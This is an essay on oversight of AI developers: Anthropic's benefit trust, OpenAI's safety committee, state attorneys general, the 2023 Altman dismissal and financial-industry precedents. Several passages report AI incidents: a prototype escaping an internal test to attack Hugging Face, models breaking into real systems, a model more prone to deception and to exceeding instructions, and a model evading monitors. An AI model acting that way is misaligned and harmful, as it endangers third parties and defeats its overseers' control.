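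Directors also owe no duty under section 365 to the people the company affects. Someone harmed by a model may have other claims against the company, but can't sue its directors for balancing interests badly. The Trust probably can't either, because its single share is far below the 2% threshold and has no market value. It would have to replace the directors instead. Stockholders can't use these sections against the trustees, because trustees are not directors.

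OpenAI's commercial company is not listed, so plaintiffs must hold the full 2%. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported a valuation of $852 billion, which makes that stake worth about $17 billion. The Foundation, with 26%, is the obvious plaintiff, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

### Enforcing the Trust

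Delaware's statute on purpose trusts lets the terms of a trust name someone to enforce it. If they name nobody, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can appoint someone. Anthropic's trust agreement, as Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, names the company and its large, long-standing stockholders as enforcers.

Neither enforcer has much reason to act against trustees who are too passive. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and the trustees elect most of the board. Managers who disliked the Trust would be glad to see it inactive. Stockholders are more likely to complain that the trustees are too strict. The agreement gives them a basis for that complaint because, according to Morley and colleagues, it requires the trustees to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. Helping to stop a lucrative release could therefore expose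 a trustee to a suit for neglecting profit, a much greater risk than doing nothing would carry.

The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, but its role is limited to keeping the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. The state's attorney general can enforce a charitable trust for the public, but Anthropic relied on the part of Delaware law that covers noncharitable purposes, which gives the attorney general no comparable role.

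Anthropic could fix much of this by adding an enforcer with no financial stake, such as a university or a public-interest group, and paying its legal costs. The enforcer might sue over every decision it disliked, so the agreement could limit its lawsuits to cases where trustees had ignored their duties, such as by refusing to read a risk assessment or leaving a director's seat empty beyond a deadline.

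### The agreements with two attorneys general

Attorneys general supervise charities because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too scattered to sue. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating, and had secured concessions on safety, the proper use of charitable assets and OpenAI staying in the state.

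The table sets out the main terms of the two agreements.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Could outsiders spot a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security questions | Rarely, because the board meets in private |
| The Committee | It stays in the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's risk thresholds allow | Only if a dispute leaks |
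| The Committee's chair | He stays off the company's board, but may attend its meetings and gets its regular papers | Only the first part |
| Notice | OpenAI tells the California Attorney General before any material change to the Committee's authority | Only if the attorney general announces it |
| Board composition | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the Committee's chair, are not on the company's board | Yes |
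| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, research access and models it reasonably needs | Hardly |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly each year on progress towards the mission | Yes |

Zico Kolter, the Committee's chair, told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the Committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to withdraw, since OpenAI had now committed to them in agreements with officials who could sue it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", depending on how seriously the directors took them.

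If OpenAI broke a promise, the attorneys general could presumably sue to enforce it or reopen their objections to the restructuring. They can also use their ordinary powers over charities, such as asking a court to correct or remove directors who neglect their duties. Those powers matter more if the Committee does nothing, because a Committee that approved every model without reading the evidence could satisfy nearly every line in the table, but its members would breach their duty of care to the Foundation.

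The attorneys general would have difficulty finding out about a breach, because they are not present when the firm makes decisions and have many other cases. No private person signed the agreements, so a researcher or customer who suspects a breach can do little except write to the attorneys general.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard published for the first anniversary, grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not the intent. By then, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all but Kolter and Christiano, were also on the company's board, up from seven in late 2025. The overlap grew while OpenAI was complying with a rule meant to separate the boards. The attorneys general could have avoided this by requiring a share of the Foundation's directors, such as a third, instead of a fixed number, to stay off the company's board.

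*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena following the Hugging Face attack, a year after the department approved the restructuring. The subpoena may rest on the agreement or on the department's general powers to investigate. Either way, an official who accepted OpenAI's promises can now demand documents from it, and could ask what the Committee knew about the agents.

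Other states have investigated OpenAI without any such agreement. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed documents on the company's business practices and effects on users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report harm from retaliation and stop the tests involved until it could show they were safe. These states relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). States can use such laws to punish the company for harm, but the laws are poorly suited to examining whether the Committee did its job, which California and Delaware are much better placed to do.

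### Anthropic has no public equivalent

Anthropic has no publicly known agreement of this kind with an attorney general. It was founded as a company, so it never needed officials' permission to stop being a charity. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but that is far too drastic a response to trustees who miss meetings.

The closest substitute may be the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It easily holds enough stock to sue under section 367, and it has a charitable purpose. But Shah, as one of its managers, would help decide whether the fund sued directors whom his own trustees had elected. This is another reason to choose managers from outside the Trust.

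Anthropic could also voluntarily promise Delaware's attorney general advance notice of changes to the Trust's powers and a yearly meeting with the trustees. Anthropic may reasonably worry about giving an elected politician influence over an AI company, but these promises would keep the attorney general informed without granting any right to make decisions.

### Musk's attempt to enforce a founding mission

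Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested whether a private person can hold a charity to account as attorneys general do. Musk, who gave $38 million in OpenAI's early years, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He wanted the court to remove them, undo the restructuring and send more than $130 billion to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

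On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

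The jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) noted, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk announced an appeal. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts came without conditions and that he had himself wanted a for-profit company. According to CBS News, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm.

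The time limit on lawsuits makes a mission harder to enforce, because missions usually erode in small steps. In the first year a plaintiff has little harm to show, and by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline for suing over the early steps may have passed. A written promise with dates helps, since each missed date is a separate, provable breach.

Musk was also an unusual plaintiff. He was a very wealthy founding donor, and he owned a competitor, which let OpenAI's lawyers describe the suit as sabotage. Most people have neither his money nor his connection to the charity, and courts normally leave it to attorneys general to protect a charity's purpose. The suit's most useful result for outsiders may have been the testimony, including Kolter's statement that the Committee had asked for two delays.

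### What the public can read

Disclosure is the weakest form of accountability because nobody has to act on what they read. At OpenAI, the public can read the signed California memorandum but not the board resolution that defines the Committee's authority.

Anthropic's charter was public before the listing, but its trust agreement and voting agreement were not. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the missing details in 2024. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish both documents at once, but thought a delay of a month or two for the listing was tolerable. On 22 October, four days before the public filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust's rules were still undisclosed. US securities rules require companies to attach their charter,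 bylaws and most important contracts to a registration statement, so its exhibits are the first place to look for either agreement.

Without the full text, outsiders depend on summaries. Morley and colleagues say a separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This is a strong right that would make it hard for trustees to blame inaction on a lack of information. But the description dates from 2023, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the terms have changed.

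Through the listing, the public learned, among other things, the trustees' pay, the directors' shareholdings and the nominating committee's say over the seventh director. Anthropic also published all seven drafts of the prospectus, according to Legal 500, so readers can trace when each provision on control appeared. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press (republished by Boston 25 News) that the incentive to be open could prove as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure, because investors ask questions and companies want their trust.

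He may be right about finances. Investors have less reason to ask whether the trustees are too lenient, unless they expect a disaster to hurt the share price. Securities law does give investors some recourse, since buyers can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without owning $2 million of stock. Anthropic told investors that the Trust's arrangements give trustees "sufficient independence" to ensure the company strikes its balance appropriately. If that proved untrue and the shares fell, investors could try to recover their losses, though the public could not.

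Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. The board chooses the standards for measuring this. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about public benefit. A company's charter or bylaws can require an outside standard instead. If that standard counted delayed releases and unfilled board seats, readers would learn something about the trustees as well as the company.

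## What the overseers have done when safety and business conflicted

The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the only time that overseers inside a major AI developer have openly used their strongest power against management. Before then, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had tried three times to set up some kind of independent check, and as far as outsiders know, none blocked anything. Since 2023, most of the evidence has come from company announcements, which usually describe decisions as made by "we" and don't make clear whether the overseers took part.

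### Google's earlier attempts

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement giving that board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. On paper, this gave the board more power than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Committee have, because it covered the technology itself as well as its release.

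Google never named the board's members. According to later press accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk attended, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The board's power depended on an event that might be decades away and that nobody knew how to test for, so it had nothing to decide in the meantime, whereas overseers who review every release at least have a reason to keep meeting.

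After the sale to Google, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. By then Google had covered years of heavy losses at the laboratory. The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could still have refused it. Anthropic's founders planned their Trust while they still controlled the company, which is probably a large part of why the Trust exists.

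Google publicly announced its third attempt in March 2019, an outside advisory council of eight people that would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition. The council had no power to stop a project, and managers had chosen its members without consulting the staff. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

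### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three others had left earlier that year, and the remaining directors had not agreed on replacements. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were two of the six, so the other four all had to agree to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which hindered their work, and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision just before the public did. Toner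 later said the directors had acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known.

On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with misconduct or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he went back to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and late that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

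By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The board and Altman reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished the investigation. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July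 2024.

### Why the board lost

Many people took the episode as proof that a board's legal power fails when staff and investors oppose it. Others blamed these directors for using their power badly.

The directors made mistakes. They had no lasting successor ready, and they surprised the investor whose computers the company depended on. The employees complained in their letter that the board had never given them written evidence despite many requests, although the board had evidence, including Sutskever's memo. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

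But better explanations might not have been enough. Sutskever had compiled the case against Altman, and by his account Murati had supplied much of the material, yet both signed the letter. If the two insiders who knew the evidence best changed sides when the company seemed about to collapse, sharing the evidence with the other employees would probably not have stopped them from signing.

The staff also had incentives that a better-written announcement would not have changed. They could go to Microsoft, which could offer them salaries, computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

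According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The nonprofit board could defend that view in law because its duty was to the mission, not the business. But if the company had collapsed, most of its researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have overseen them. Everyone involved could see that the directors' last resort would have destroyed the company without slowing the research much.

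Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff seems to have hurt the board's position more than the board's own mistakes did. Better preparation could still have won the directors better terms. A full board, a willing successor and a private warning to Microsoft might have given them weeks to make their case. Boards do sometimes succeed in removing a powerful founder, as when Travis Kalanick left Uber in 2017, but in that case large investors wanted him gone.

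The episode is limited evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and WilmerHale also found a breakdown of trust. Employees who would quit over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a month's delay to a model that had failed its tests. Nobody has seen staff choose between their overseers and their managers on a question like that.

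### What OpenAI's Committee has done

OpenAI launched a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Four days later, OpenAI announced that the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. The same announcement made the Committee independent, so at least part of the review seems to have happened while Altman was still a member. The Committee did its review before the launch, as it should have, but its report contained no sign that the review had changed anything.

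The best evidence of resistance is Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the Committee had formally requested two delays. He had earlier told O'Brien that it could ask for delays "until certain mitigations are met", which suggests that the requests were meant to set conditions for a launch more than to cancel it. The two requests show that the Committee does not approve everything, but outsiders cannot tell whether the delays were expensive for OpenAI without knowing which models were affected and how long the delays were.

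The Committee's next recorded involvement came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing what had happened with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It was also regularly briefing the Committee on new controls that slowed its research, and planned to go over the findings with the Committee at the end. The announcement credited the company, not the Committee, with introducing the controls and shutting down the more capable of the models involved.

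That model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It escaped during an internal test in which the company had deliberately reduced the models' refusals of cyberattack requests, so even a diligent Committee could not have prevented the attack by vetoing a release. The Committee might have prevented it by using its power to require safeguards, if it knew how the company ran such tests.

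After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The Committee therefore had little time to discuss the finding before it became public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

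These pauses kept OpenAI's largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner, who had criticized the company for several years, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that takes.

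Deciding what counts as enough time is a natural job for the Committee. According to Fortune, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical threshold so that it could work out further protections. OpenAI paused part of the work, then carried on at a smaller scale under stricter controls. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this kept the commitment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. In 2024, OpenAI had promised that the Committee would approve the framework for judging launches. The Committee could say publicly, in a few sentences, whether it thought the pause was sufficient and whether it had approved the new text.

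OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and that OpenAI believed its safeguards were good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the previous model, so about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

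OpenAI created the Committee to check judgements such as whether those results justified a release, but neither document mentions the Committee. It probably reviewed Astra, because it is supposed to hear about safety tests before every major launch. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities and monitored every use of the model with tools, and it said the monitoring took significant computing power. The Committee may have insisted on some of these protections, but managers could equally have chosen them without it.

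In late September, by contrast, the company scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly on alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, and describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

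Paul Christiano had joined the Committee less than three weeks before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. He may have influenced the decision, but there are several other possible explanations. OpenAI was under investigation, it had just paused training again because of misbehaving agents, and a second scandal would have been very damaging. Managers may also have expected the Committee to refuse and decided against release themselves. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, and overseen by the Committee. It said that "we" held back the model, which doesn't tell readers whether the Committee voted, received a briefing or read about it afterwards.

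Two later disputes could show more. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their appeal to the Committee. Korbak and colleagues wrote that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had talked directly to board members about his work with other companies, so some overseers may know first-hand whether he had permission. In November California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest that number in court, but if it is roughly right, an obvious question for the Committee is how many of the incidents it heard about at the time.

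### What Anthropic's Trust has done

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The change was as clear a conflict between safety and business as Anthropic has had in public, although the company did not see it that way. It argued that a developer who pauses while others continue may not make anyone safer.

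The policy gave the trustees a right to be consulted on changes, so they presumably gave their views before the board voted. The three trustees at the time had elected at most three of the six directors, and they could not have blocked the rewrite by themselves. They could have objected publicly, or later replaced directors who had voted for it. Nothing public suggests that they did either.

That is consistent with the trustees having argued against the change and lost, or with their having agreed with it, which wouldn't be a failure of oversight. But a promise to pause matters most when it becomes inconvenient, and the Trust was one of very few bodies with a formal chance to defend it. Anthropic could have published one sentence stating whether the trustees supported the new policy.

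Anthropic had its own incidents in the summer, when it found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. In a post at the end of August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, and a pause of this kind is surely such a decision. Knowing whether the trustees asked for it, approved it or heard about it later would reveal a good deal about how that advice works. The Trust was also losing Cuéllar in August.

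Along with the founders' new voting share, the nominating committee gained a say over the seventh seat and, on thezvi's reading, founders and employees gained the power to overrule the Trust. The trustees had more formal power over these changes than over the safety policy, because the Trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, probably had to agree to the new limit on the seventh seat.

The board also had to approve the new charter. If the seat Jay Kreps left in May was still empty, the Trust's three directors made up half the board and could have forced a tie by voting together. The chief executive was to control the founders' share jointly with six others, and this conflict of interest would probably have kept him from breaking the tie. The Trust's directors therefore probably had the votes to block the arrangement or bargain over it.

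The trustees may have bargained. They might reasonably have preferred the new override, held by founders and employees who care about the mission, to the original one, which investors could have used. They may also have believed that founder control was the best protection against pressure from the stock market. Or they may have accepted what the founders wanted because they didn't want a fight just before a very large listing. The trustees gave up some control over their most important seat, and the public doesn't know what they received in return.

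### How to read silence

An overseer who never objects in public may be persuading managers in private or approving everything they propose. Public silence is stronger evidence that there was no argument if an argument would probably have become public.

Suppose a diligent overseer would have argued with managers over ten releases. If each argument had a 20% chance of leaking, all ten would stay secret only about 11% of the time, so silence would be fairly strong evidence that the arguments never happened. If confidentiality rules cut that chance to 2%, all ten would stay secret about 82% of the time, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from silence. OpenAI's Committee looks closer to the second case, because its two requests for delay became public only through a lawsuit. A developer with strict confidentiality rules also can't cite the absence of public disputes as evidence that its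 oversight works.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has faced the same suspicion because it meets in secret to rule on government surveillance requests and approves nearly all of them. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, responded to critics by reporting that 24.4% of requests over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. This figure was far more informative than the approval rate, and publishing it disclosed nothing about any target.

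Overseers at an AI developer could keep the same kind of record.

| What to compare | If they persuade in private | If they approve everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers' first proposal and the final decision | Dates, access limits or safeguards often change after the review | The two nearly always match |
| Date of the first briefing and date of the launch | Weeks apart, with follow-up questions in between | A few days apart |
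| Minutes and the managers' briefing | The overseers record reasons of their own | The minutes repeat the briefing |
| Accounts of safety staff | Staff can name a plan that the overseers changed | Staff can't think of one |

The first comparison can mislead, because managers who expect a refusal may bring only cautious proposals. A strong overseer would then approve nearly everything and look weak. Early drafts might show that managers dropped an idea because they knew the overseers would reject it. If proposals became bolder after a demanding member left, that member had probably been restraining managers.

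Most of this applies less well to the Trust, which decides few things about particular models. A useful record of its work would show its advice on each change to the safety policy, its reasons for keeping or replacing each director, and how the directors it elected voted when the board was split. Anthropic could publish this after a year or two without revealing much to rivals.

Neither company currently has to publish records of what its overseers did. California's suit may produce part of the Committee's record sooner, since the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over minutes and briefings. No comparable case is known against Anthropic, so the trustees' part in the events of 2026 is likely to stay private for longer unless they choose to describe it.

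## Public-interest directors required by law at exchanges and Federal Home Loan Banks

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their own internal overseers, and both bodies are too new to show much about how such overseers behave over time. Financial institutions have had similar overseers for far longer. In 1932 a US federal regulator began appointing directors to the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders. In 1938 the brokers who ran the New York Stock Exchange admitted three representatives of the public to their board. The law now requires public representatives at both kinds of institution and at India's stock exchanges.

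### The Federal Home Loan Banks

Congress created the Federal Home Loan Banks to revive the mortgage market in the Great Depression. There are now eleven, each a regional cooperative owned by the commercial banks, credit unions, insurers and other institutions that borrow from it. Together they had about 6,500 members in 2023. They do not lend to the public. They can raise money cheaply, partly because investors may expect the government to support them in a crisis, although it doesn't guarantee their debts. They are also exempt from most income taxes. In return they have a public mission to support housing and community development, and each must put at least a tenth of its earnings into affordable housing.

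Members and the public can want different things from this arrangement. Members gain from cheap loans and good dividends, while a family looking for an affordable home has no vote and gains only if some of the benefit reaches people beyond the members.

For most of the banks' history, the regulator chose some of their directors. GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, traces how the rules changed. At first, members elected nine of each bank's directors and the regulator appointed two. Later, members elected eight and the regulator appointed six, and in 1989 Congress required two of those six to come from organisations with a record of representing consumers or communities.

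The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 ended the appointments. Under section 1427 of title 12 of the US Code, officers and directors of member institutions must hold a majority of the seats on each board, and independent directors must hold at least two-fifths. At least two of the independent directors must be public-interest directors, who need more than four years' experience representing consumers or communities on matters such as credit, housing or banking services. The act also created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to supervise the banks, and FHFA's *Federal Home Loan Bank Boards of Directors* (2009) implemented the new provisions.

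Each bank's board now nominates independent directors after consulting an advisory council of people from community and nonprofit groups, and the bank's members then vote. A nominee who stands unopposed needs at least a fifth of all eligible votes. FHFA checks nominees' qualifications and can send comments that the board must consider, but it doesn't formally approve or reject anyone. FHFA officials told GAO of only one candidate who had failed to meet the requirements.

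At the Federal Home Loan Banks, the borrowers, who have the most to gain, elect every director who is supposed to represent the public. Anthropic's nominating committee has similar control over one of the Trust's four seats.

GAO surveyed all 189 directors who served in 2014. Of the 165 who commented on the new elections, 134 were in favour, mainly because boards could now look for the skills they lacked. But these directors were judging a rule that gave boards more control over their own membership, and GAO did not measure whether elected directors made different decisions from appointed ones.

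There were also very few public-interest directors. In 2014 there were 26 across what were then twelve banks, two more than the legal minimum. On a 15-member board with nine directors from member institutions, the two public-interest directors would need six other votes for a majority. Even if all six independent directors voted together, the nine member directors could outvote them.

The independent seats changed who sat on the boards. About two-thirds of the independent directors told GAO they had expertise in affordable housing, and independents accounted for 71% of the women on the boards and 81% of the directors from racial or ethnic minorities. That has some value, since a director who has built affordable housing can ask questions that a commercial banker wouldn't think of. But these figures describe the directors and give little evidence of what the boards did.

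### What the regulator's review found

Fifteen years after the act, the regulator, FHFA, published *FHLBank System at 100* (2023), its first comprehensive review of the system in decades. More than 230 people spoke at its public events and nearly 600 sent written comments. FHFA concluded that the system's connection to housing and community development had become less direct. Many member institutions had shifted their focus elsewhere, and the banks' affordable housing programmes, though useful, were small relative to the need.

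The review also criticised executive pay, which the banks had set by comparison with commercial banks of similar size, even though a Federal Home Loan Bank takes less risk and has a public mission. The law required every board that approved those salaries to have at least two public-interest directors.

Much of the drift came from changes in the mortgage market that no board controls, so it would be unfair to conclude that the directors were useless. Their effect is also hard to isolate. Every bank has them, in almost the same numbers, so there is no bank without them for comparison. Comparing the years before and after 2008 doesn't help either, because the banks also acquired a new regulator that year, during a financial crisis, and directors' average pay was soon more than three times the old limit. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Cites FHLB Governance 'Shortcomings'* quotes the regulator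 as saying that board and management oversight improved at most of the banks in 2010, but that judgement covers whole boards and reflects the combined effect of these changes.

FHFA probably has better evidence in its files. Its examiners visit every bank each year and review board minutes, so the agency could count how often public-interest directors dissented, or how often a proposal changed after they objected. No such count appears to be public.

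FHFA decided that the test for these directors needed clarifying, to emphasise that a nominee must have advocated for consumers or communities, or otherwise acted mainly for their direct benefit. This suggests that some boards had been choosing people who were not obvious advocates.

FHFA's *Federal Home Loan Bank System Boards of Directors and Executive Management* (November 2024) proposed to write that test into the regulations. It would also have made former member directors wait two years before taking an independent seat, and let boards remove a director for cause, including poor performance, by a two-thirds vote. On the board of 15, that is ten votes, so the nine member directors would have needed only one independent director's support to remove a colleague they found troublesome. FHFA meant this power to be used against idle directors, but it could also have intimidated active ones.

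FHFA withdrew the proposal in October 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Published Proposed Rules* explained that the agency no longer intended to issue a final rule. A statute had preserved the seats for decades, but how much they mattered still depended on whether the head of the regulator took an interest in them.

### The New York Stock Exchange and the Whitney case

A stock exchange is in an awkward position because it disciplines the brokers it sells services to. In the 1930s, brokers also owned the New York Stock Exchange. Richard Whitney had been its president for five years, and when his firm collapsed in March 1938, it emerged that he had been stealing from clients. The first theft to come out involved $125,000 in securities belonging to the New York Yacht Club, according to TIME's *Ex-Knight*.

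The exchange expelled Whitney and adopted a new constitution within hours, as the SEC Historical Society recounts. It now had a smaller board of governors and a paid president, the broker William McChesney Martin. The committee behind the reforms had also wanted public representatives to help nominate the governors. But the exchange kept its old nominating committee for the 1938 elections, according to a letter by William O. Douglas (1938), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. Douglas didn't press the point and told the nominating committee that choosing governors was up to the exchange's members.

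That September he sent Martin a telegram congratulating him on recruiting three "outstanding men" to represent the public. They were Carle Conway, who had led the reform committee, Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, and General Robert Wood of the retailer Sears, Roebuck.

Their first serious test came within three months. Testimony to the SEC had indicated that some members of the exchange knew about Whitney's crimes before he was caught. On 1 November the SEC sent the testimony to the exchange and pointed out that its rules allowed it to suspend or expel members for conduct that harmed it. According to a December 1938 record of his meeting with the Commission, Martin said the governors discussed the matter for at least two hours. They voted 27 to 1 to take no further action, with Hutchins casting the only vote against.

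The other two public representatives voted with the majority, and Hutchins's dissent changed nothing at the exchange. He resigned, "not visibly aiding the public", as TIME's *Hutchins Huff* put it. That is a little harsh, although his resignation did remove the only governor who had voted for an investigation.

The governors had to answer to a regulator, and on 27 December Douglas wrote to Martin to criticise the decision. Martin (1939) rejected the motives Douglas ascribed to the board, but agreed that they should reconsider how exchanges and the SEC divided the power to discipline brokers. An Anthropic trustee who lost a vote on a dangerous model would have no official in Douglas's position to take up the argument.

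### More public seats, and the dispute over Richard Grasso's pay

In 1972 the exchange gave the public a much larger share of its board, giving it ten public directors, ten from the securities industry and a full-time chairman. Martin, who had by then chaired the Federal Reserve, advised it on the reorganisation.

In 1975 Congress made public representation a condition of running a stock exchange. Section 6(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an exchange to give its members fair representation in choosing directors. It also requires at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue shares, and who has no association with a broker or dealer. The New York Stock Exchange went far beyond this minimum, and by 2003 twelve of its 24 outside directors represented the public.

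In August of that year the exchange disclosed that its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, was to receive $139.5 million in accumulated pay and benefits. His job included overseeing the regulation of Wall Street firms, and executives of those firms sat on the board that had approved his pay. The public directors did not share that conflict, but they did not stop the award. One of them, the former New York State comptroller H. Carl McCall, chaired the compensation committee when it agreed to his new contract. Several directors later said they had not understood how large the total would be.

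Once the figure was public, pension funds, floor traders and the SEC's chairman all demanded explanations. On 17 September the board voted 13 to 7 to ask Grasso to resign, and he did. The public directors had let the award through for years, but they reversed themselves about three weeks after outsiders saw the number. This suggests that they had failed partly because they lacked information and partly because nobody was watching them.

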